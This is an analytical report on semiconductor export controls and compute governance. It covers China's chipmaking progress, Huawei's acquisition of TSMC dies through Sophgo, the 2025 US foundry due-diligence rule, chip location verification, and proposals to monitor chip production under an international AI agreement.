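Volume production would come later still. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers took about 12 years to start using the technology in volume. They first needed brighter light sources, better mirrors and machines that could run for weeks without a breakdown. China could move faster because it knows the approach works and can hire people who have done it before. Epoch AI still doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready for production until after 2030.

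In the meantime, Huawei also plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. It introduced the technique, LogicFolding, in a phone processor in 2026 but does not plan to use it in an accelerator until 2030. Yield explains much of the delay, since both dies in a stack have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies measuring 137 mm² work, about half of the two-die stacks made from them would work. With the same density of defects, only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei could raise the yield by testing dies before joining them or by stacking smaller ones.

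### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

McGuire argues that the controls are working, and that Huawei's own published plans show it falling further behind. The comparison between N+3 and N6 is good evidence for this view, because the two processes have similar density and the main difference is access to equipment. TSMC began making N6 chips in volume in 2020. Huawei's first phones with N+3 processors appeared in late 2025, and SMIC still needed more steps to make the processors. SMIC's 2018 order also suggests that the company would have started learning to use EUV years ago if allowed.

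Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called American chip controls a failure that pushed China to develop its own industry. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports him. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, and that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which can pay for better chips and more fabs. However, the shift away from Nvidia comes mostly from American limits on selling finished accelerators and from the Chinese government discouraging Nvidia purchases, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of controls on equipment.

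China's toolmakers are the better evidence that equipment controls backfired. When SMIC could buy proven machines from Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron, it had little reason to risk a production line on a Chinese newcomer. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers, who now help them find and fix faults. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. But China was funding its chip industry long before the 2022 controls, so it would have made some of this progress anyway.

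SMIC's N+3 process is weaker evidence of self-reliance than it looks, because SMIC developed it mainly on foreign machines bought before 2022, with some Chinese ones. If the foreign machines wear out and SMIC can't get parts or service, it could lose existing capacity.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. There is strong evidence that the controls have slowed China's production of accelerators, and this will probably remain true until about 2030. The evidence that they sped up Chinese toolmaking consists mostly of investment and early products, which have yet to produce many advanced chips. If a Chinese EUV machine were working in volume production soon after 2030, the controls would appear to have delayed China by several years while creating a permanent competitor to ASML.

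The same trade-off applies to machines that the controls do not yet cover. LogicFolding depends on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, and China can still import most of the machines for it. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A ban would probably delay Huawei's stacked accelerators, but it would also send Chinese orders to Naura, a Chinese toolmaker that introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

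## Controlling AI chips at the foundry: the Huawei dies and the US rule of 2025

Many of the dies in Huawei's accelerators came from TSMC rather than SMIC, even though the United States had barred Huawei from ordering them there. The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to check who designed an advanced chip and how large it is before they export it.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

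Asia Times reported that TechInsights published its analysis of a Huawei AI training card on 9 October 2024. The card's Ascend 910B processor contained a die that TSMC had made. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Huawei had obtained such dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own.

TSMC told the Commerce Department about the problem and said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, Li reported in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo. Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* that Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC the results of an internal investigation. TSMC later cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

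Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The House committee, citing SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at about $500 million. The two estimates are consistent. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, that money would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would need to yield 40 good dies. That is plausible because a wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest printable size.

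Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC's dies in several samples of Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could build a million of them from two million dies if every die survived packaging. A 910C has about four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100, so a million would equal nearly half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The orders made up only about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024.

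In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025). Export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei* describes the penalty as already imposed. That is probably a mistake, because the House committee still called it "potential" in August 2026. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced an outcome.

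### How the foundry rule works

Earlier controls depended on a chip's performance, which a foundry cannot easily check. Its contract may forbid it from studying the customer's design files, and performance is hard to work out even with them. In 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

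BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below must now presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Unless the company overcomes this presumption, it must follow all the rules for restricted chips, including the need for a licence to export them anywhere in the world.

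One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip has a trusted designer. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Google's parent company, Alphabet. An unlisted designer can still count as "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and gives the foundry information about itself.

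Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS a report on each authorised designer, with the number of chips sold and a completed questionnaire. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on American sanctions lists, and whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. Overpayment is a weaker warning sign during a shortage, when honest customers also offer extra money for wafers.

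For other designers, the foundry can rely on a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies does. The packager must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The packager does not count the transistors individually. BIS uses an approximation for each die:

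transistor count ≈ transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

The count for a package with several dies is the sum of the dies' counts. The foundry knows its own process and the size of each die, so it does not have to trust the customer's description of the chip.

Overcoming the presumption does not remove the controls on finished chips. TSMC can make accelerators for Nvidia because Nvidia is an approved designer, but Nvidia still needs a licence to sell its restricted accelerators in China.

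### A phone processor and an accelerator

Suppose a small company that is neither approved nor authorised orders a phone processor from TSMC, and another customer orders a large accelerator. Both chips use a 3 nm process that can fit about 220 million transistors per mm².

| | Phone processor | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies in the package | one of 100 mm² | two of 800 mm² |
| HBM | no | yes |
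| Approximate transistor count | 22 billion | 352 billion |
| Limit in 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |

Under the 2025 rule, TSMC can package the phone processor itself, confirm its transistor count and export it without a licence. An approved packager such as Amkor can do the same. If the customer wants the bare dies sent to a packager that BIS has not approved, TSMC needs a licence, even for the same chip.

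The same phone chip could exceed the limit if it were made on a newer process. At TechInsights' estimate of 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's 2 nm node, a 100 mm² die would count as having 31.3 billion transistors, which is above the limit for 2026 but below the one for 2027. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek are approved designers, so the problem mainly affects newcomers.

The accelerator has nearly 12 times as many transistors as the limit allows, so whether TSMC needs a licence depends on who designed it. TSMC can go ahead without one if the designer is Nvidia. A German start-up could qualify as an authorised designer by supplying the required information. A company with a Chinese parent could not qualify, wherever its own offices were, so TSMC would need a licence.

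The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer. The dies would also have exceeded the rule's transistor limit. A 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors per mm², so a die reaches the limit at about 330 mm², and Huawei's Ascend dies are larger than that.

### From legal doubt to a stricter rule

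Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a different measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, created a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, and the foundry rule relied on that requirement. A foundry could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence, even for chips that it had to presume were restricted.

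In August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed it all along. TSMC had good reason to be careful because it still faced a possible billion-dollar penalty. Moolenaar warned that if foundries decided the licence requirement did not apply to them, the risk of another case like Sophgo's would rise sharply.

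In June, Senator Jim Banks co-wrote a letter asking for tighter rules on chips that foundries make for the overseas units of Chinese companies, Alper reported. BIS had confirmed in guidance on 31 May that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even when they operate outside the country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

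BIS had meanwhile given designers more time. Under the original rule, a designer could count as authorised after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS expected about 20 more designers to be approved as a result. A designer that applies on the last day would lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then.

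The administration tightened the rule in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the change as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule took effect on 19 November and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule also gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, so the phone-chip company in the example might now need a licence.

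The November rule removes much of the doubt about whether the foundry rule is in force, because BIS would have had no reason to narrow the exceptions to a rule it had abandoned.

BIS does not appear to have announced any penalties under the foundry rule. No second case like Sophgo's has become public, but this is only weak evidence that the rule works. The first case became public only after TSMC had made about two million dies, when an outside company took apart a Huawei product.

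### Why check at the foundry

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so BIS chose to collect its reports from foundries, a handful of which can provide information about a much larger number of designers and packagers. A designer that TSMC turns away has few alternatives, and Samsung and Intel are subject to the same rule. Huawei has since turned to SMIC, which is much less productive.

Foundry orders are also large. At 18 accelerators per wafer, a foundry that refused an order for 1,000 wafers a month would prevent the production of 18,000 accelerators a month. Once those chips were made, customs officers would have to find them in many separate shipments. Design and production take years, so a foundry also has time to ask questions.

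TSMC already checks its customers' forecasts with the cloud companies that buy from them, to avoid building fabs for false orders. The same check could expose a little-known designer that orders hundreds of thousands of accelerators but has no obvious buyers.

### What happens after the chips leave

A foundry knows who designed a chip and where it sent the dies, but usually not who will use the finished product. An approved designer may sell accelerators to a server maker, which sells servers to a cloud company, which rents them to customers in several countries. Checks at the foundry therefore do little to stop the smuggling of genuine Nvidia chips.

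The United States controls finished chips separately. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most powerful chips to China, and it tightened the limits a year later. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now review applications to export these chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default.

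The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. An exporter must also show that its Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity away from American users of similar or more advanced chips. This is hard to show during a wafer shortage, because a full fab that makes a wafer for China could have made it for someone else.

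The November 2026 rule added controls on finished chips. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. They also need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

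Enforcement has focused on finished chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

### The cost to ordinary customers

BIS expected the 2025 rule to lead to 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. The estimate covers paperwork but leaves out most of what would worry a small chip designer, such as legal fees and delays.

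Approved designers are exempt from the quarterly reports, and most of the 33 on the original list are large American companies. A start-up that is waiting for approval or a licence may lose its production slot to one of them. When TSMC cannot supply all its customers, it has little reason to spend time on a small customer with difficult paperwork.

The transistor count also affects products unrelated to AI. A large server processor or network switch can exceed 30 billion transistors, so an unapproved designer may need a licence for these too. A test based on performance would be more precise, but it would again rely on the customer's description.

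The November changes could particularly hurt South Korean companies. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, reported concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. They had used the approved-packager route to handle orders quickly for designers in other countries. Samsung has more to lose than TSMC from turning away small customers because it is still trying to build up its foundry business.

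### Relying on Taiwan and South Korea

The United States claims authority over foreign fabs because they use American machines, software or technology. It can threaten to cut off supplies or fine a company that breaks the rules. But employees of TSMC and Samsung do most of the checks, and American officials generally need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site or question people there. Nine of the 24 approved packaging companies are Taiwanese and six are South Korean.

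Taiwan added its own controls in June 2025, when it began requiring Taiwanese companies to get government approval before exporting chips or chipmaking equipment to Huawei or SMIC, TechPowerUp reported. Taiwan's authorities can enforce these controls themselves, but they still have to detect orders that Huawei places through other companies.

South Korea has more reason to object to the American rule if Samsung loses customers because of it while most of the approved designers are American. The United States could force compliance by withholding machines or parts, but that would also reduce output at fabs that American AI companies need.

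## What scarcity and new foundries mean for compute governance

The American foundry rule is a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute. Governments could use similar methods to check that developers follow safety rules, or to enforce a treaty that limits how they train AI. All such plans depend on conditions in the chip industry that the shortage and the new fabs could change.

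### The case for governing AI through chips

The best-known argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 19 authors, some of them at OpenAI. It has three main premises:

1. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute, both to train them and to serve many users.
2. Governments can detect compute, count it and withhold it. Big data centres use a lot of electricity, chips have measurable speeds, and two people cannot use the same chip for different work at the same moment.
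3. A few companies make the chips and the machines behind them, so a government can influence most of the supply by dealing with a few firms.

Algorithms, data and trained models are harder to control than chips because people can copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

If the premises hold, governments can use compute to see who can build powerful AI, influence who builds it, and stop people who break the rules. The paper discusses policies such as an international chip registry, but its authors disagree about which are desirable. They would exempt small-scale computing, and they warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, leak trade secrets or concentrate power.

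### Better algorithms and the need for compute

Spending in 2026 supports the first premise. OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not commit hundreds of billions of dollars to compute if they could stay at the frontier without it. However, final training runs use only a small part of that compute. A rule that limits the size of a single run would not restrict most of the experiments developers use to find better methods.

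Those better methods are the main objection to the premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 accelerators today would need about 3,300 next year and 120 in four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

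The usual reply is that developers with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15, while that of a developer stuck with the same chips grows only by a factor of three.

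Limits on compute can therefore keep a developer behind its rivals, but they can't stop a particular ability from needing less compute over time. That may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. Such limits are much less useful against a danger that arises at a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can help design a pathogen. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is more intrusive than limiting compute and probably harder to verify.

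### Finding, counting and withholding chips

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

Inference is easier to spread out than training. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, and separate copies don't need fast connections to each other. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate AI while companies are developing it, before there are copies to find. This does not help once someone has published or stolen a dangerous model. A criminal group could then run one copy without the large data centres that a service with millions of users would still need.

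Counting chips works best when companies publish figures or outsiders can check orders. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four, even though Huawei is one of the most closely studied companies in the industry.

Withholding chips has proved harder. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

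Chinese companies could also use chips they didn't own. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), they had legally obtained up to a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia. The American rule of November 2026 restricted this. A gap in the controls had allowed the practice, but it also suggests that the controls were partly working, because companies would have less reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could easily buy them at home.

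Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on how many chips nobody is monitoring, whatever their share of the total. If the world's stock of compute keeps tripling each year, today's chips will make up only a ninth of it in two years, but a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s will still be able to train the same models as now, and better ones as algorithms improve. The shortage also keeps old chips in use for longer, as the H100's rental price shows.

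### Checking where a chip is

Most of the practical work in 2026 was on checking the location of chips after export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, which sends back proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

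greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A smuggler can delay a chip's response but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away and cannot be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

The method has limits. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a check there would have to detect differences in response time of about a millisecond. A slow network can make an honest owner look suspicious. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, though that shows officials where to start looking. Or the smuggler can try to extract the chip's secret key so that another computer can answer for it. The check also can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays outside China.

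*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, was more cautious, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It recommended combining signals with physical inspections. It concluded that such checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention.

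The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that many of its overseas cloud customers would have to use tracking software, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to believe.

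The bill may still produce weak checks. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals, as Rehman (2026) pointed out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Owners who know when inspectors are coming would have time to hide smuggled chips or bring missing ones back. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill does not require remote kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. Officials might therefore learn that a chip was in China without being able to turn it off.

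### How many sites a monitor would have to watch

New foundries most directly affect the premise that chip production is concentrated. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips used TSMC's 5 nm process family, which probably ran in only two or three plants.

The table counts sites where companies make processors in volume at roughly TSMC's 5 nm level or better. It also includes SMIC's less advanced lines in Shanghai, because they make Huawei's accelerators. A site with several fabs counts once.

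| Company | Sites in late 2026 | Planned additions by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung, Arizona | Kumamoto (2028), Taichung (2028) |
| Samsung | Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek | Taylor (2027), Yongin (2029) |
| Intel | Oregon, Arizona, Ireland | none counted |
| Rapidus | none | Chitose (2027–28) |
| Tesla and SpaceX | none | Grimes County (2028) |
| SMIC | Shanghai | not known |
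| Total | 10 | 6 more, making 16 |

Yongin and Grimes County are the least certain sites. Samsung's site in Yongin is still being cleared, and its first fab may make memory. Terafab, in Grimes County, will probably miss its 2028 target. Without these two sites, the total for 2030 would be 14. The count leaves out Intel's delayed site in Ohio, TSMC's possible site in Texas, any Chinese fabs that the government has not disclosed, and memory and packaging plants.

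Sixteen sites would be few enough to inspect, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Production will also be more concentrated than the number of sites suggests, because TSMC will probably still make the great majority of accelerators outside China in 2030.

The harder problem is getting governments to agree. Today's sites are in Taiwan, the United States, South Korea, Ireland and China, and Japan will have one too. Each government could refuse inspections or demand something in return. But spreading sites across countries also makes it less likely that one war or earthquake will destroy both the chip supply and the system for monitoring it.

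### Control further up the supply chain

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all buy EUV machines from ASML, and other equipment from a small group of American, Japanese and European companies. If more foundries learn to make accelerators, governments may rely less on TSMC's records and more on controls over chipmaking machines.

Congress was moving in this direction in December 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. During negotiations, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing into a requirement for American permission. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear part of the cost of the US policy.

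Equipment controls can stop a country from building an advanced fab years before the fab would make any chips. They are much less useful for controlling which chips a fab makes once it has its machines, because the same EUV machine can print phone processors or AI accelerators. The supplier can still withhold parts and service, but that would reduce production of both.

Counting HBM stacks would be a better way to track accelerators. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make much HBM outside China, and phones don't use it. Suppose memory makers report shipping 8 million stacks for accelerators that use eight each. If foundries and packagers report only 800,000 accelerators, enough memory for another 200,000 is unaccounted for. The extra stacks might be in a warehouse, but inspectors would know to ask about them. This method would miss accelerators without HBM, such as half of those Epoch AI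 expected Huawei to make in 2026.

Terafab would remove another source of information. When Nvidia orders chips from TSMC, both companies keep records, as does the cloud company that buys the accelerators. At Terafab, Musk's companies would handle every stage from design to use, so there might be no sale to record. Chips that stayed in the United States would not need an export licence either.

Terafab would not be secret, since it would be enormous and its owners would buy machines from outside suppliers. The US government could also require reports on its output. But unless TSMC ran the plant, inspectors would have only one group of companies' records to check. If SpaceX puts its accelerators in orbit, inspectors could count them before launch but not visit them afterwards.

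Neither American reporting rules nor inspectors can reach SMIC without China's consent. SMIC's small share of world output is only partly reassuring, because Huawei makes far less compute than Nvidia but still far more than a serious AI project needs. American controls can make such a project slower and more expensive, but a worldwide limit on AI development would need China's agreement.

### What scarcity changes

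The shortage already limits AI development, though no government planned it. People who want more time for safety research may welcome this, but it slows useful work as well as dangerous work, and it will end when enough new fabs open. The shortage also gives developers a stronger reason to find algorithms that need less compute, which would weaken later controls on compute.

Scarcity favours rich buyers over universities and start-ups, as the H100 shortage showed. This makes monitoring easier, since a government can learn a lot by watching a few developers, but it also concentrates power. Sastry and colleagues list that concentration as a main risk of compute governance, and a licensing system with expensive paperwork would add to it. Governments could offset some of the effect by reserving compute for public research, though during a shortage this would leave less for other buyers.

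Scarcity also changes the argument about exports, because when TSMC has no spare capacity, an exported accelerator may mean one fewer for an American buyer. This reasoning was behind the Gain AI Act of 2025, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. The American licence rules for the H200 later adopted a similar idea.

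How much an export reduces the supply for American buyers depends on what is scarce. The H200 uses TSMC's 5 nm family, so making more H200s leaves fewer wafers for Blackwell but does not directly take wafers from Rubin, which uses 3 nm. However, the H200 and Rubin both need HBM. If American companies cannot find enough electricity or building sites at home, chips kept in the United States might sit idle. Political Wire quoted the Journal's suggestion that American companies could instead take over the overseas chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent.

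The shortage probably makes export controls easier to pass, because Nvidia can sell a chip elsewhere if it can't sell it to China. If supply catches up, each banned sale will cost Nvidia revenue, and it will have stronger reasons to lobby against the controls.

Putting American buyers first would be riskier if Congress also gave them priority over buyers in allied countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply the machines, memory and wafers. If their own companies had to wait behind American ones for the finished accelerators, those governments would have less reason to enforce American rules.

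### The dispute over selling chips to China

Dario Amodei and Thompson hold opposite views on whether China should get advanced chips. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He reasons that Chinese developers are short of compute and that advanced AI could be decisive in a conflict, so selling them chips gives away America's main advantage.

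Thompson wants China to depend on American chips and on TSMC, so that China would lose something by attacking Taiwan. He thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because it depends on factories that the other side could easily destroy. In Stratechery, he therefore supported the Trump administration's decision to allow Nvidia sales to China, and he would let Huawei order from TSMC too. He would ban sales of chipmaking machines to China so that it couldn't easily replace the chips it bought.

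Thompson's plan could give Huawei much more compute. If TSMC makes 1.3 million 3 nm wafers for AI in 2028 and Huawei gets 5% of them, Huawei would have 65,000 wafers, enough for about 1.2 million accelerators at 18 per wafer. If each were as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would provide about five times as much compute as all the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026. Huawei would also need HBM, but the United States bans HBM exports to China. The wafers would have to come from TSMC's other customers, so the plan would hurt them most during a shortage.

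Another difficulty is that China's government may not want to depend on Nvidia and has discouraged purchases from it. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and chips. But the figures support the claim that exports could greatly increase China's compute. Thompson's claim that dependence would prevent an attack is much harder to test. One advantage of his approach for governance is that TSMC would have a record of every wafer it made for Huawei, while SMIC's output is largely hidden. But that record would be of little use if nobody could control the chips after delivery.

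For now Congress is closer to Amodei's position. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. They are the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The third would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Monitoring chip production under an international agreement

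MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days.

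Inspectors would follow processor dies and HBM from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips reached a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of an executive council led by the United States and China. The stricter rule for machines makes sense because an accelerator is useful for only a few years, while a fab could go on supplying a country that left the agreement.

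Scher and colleagues point to a 1987 missile treaty that let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which is enough for about 450 accelerators at 18 per wafer.

A fab could also cheat by under-reporting its yield. Suppose it processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 60% of the dies work. It has 36,000 good dies, enough for 18,000 accelerators at two dies each. If it reports a yield of 50%, it can hide 6,000 good dies, enough for 3,000 accelerators. To catch this, inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch workers destroy them, and they would learn yield figures that foundries keep secret. The draft partly deals with this by counting broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. A new foundry would be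 harder to check than TSMC, because its yields would be low and change quickly.

After installation, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers building similar limits into the chips. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms that could resist a capable government are two to five years away, and they want inspectors on site until then.

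Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a less restrictive agreement. The United States, China and every other country with advanced chip factories would create an agency like the IAEA, which would set limits on computation and could lower them as algorithms improved. Each country that gained an advanced chip factory would join the negotiations.

Taiwan's place in either agreement would be difficult to settle, because Taiwan has more of the relevant fabs than anyone else and China does not accept it as a state. One partial precedent is that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

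MIRI's draft would also allow its council to cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. The draft would restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which could stop work on new process nodes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and warn that delay will make it harder as chips spread and bottlenecks ease. The new fabs add a financial obstacle, because a low cap would leave TSMC, Samsung and the governments that subsidised them with very expensive idle factories.
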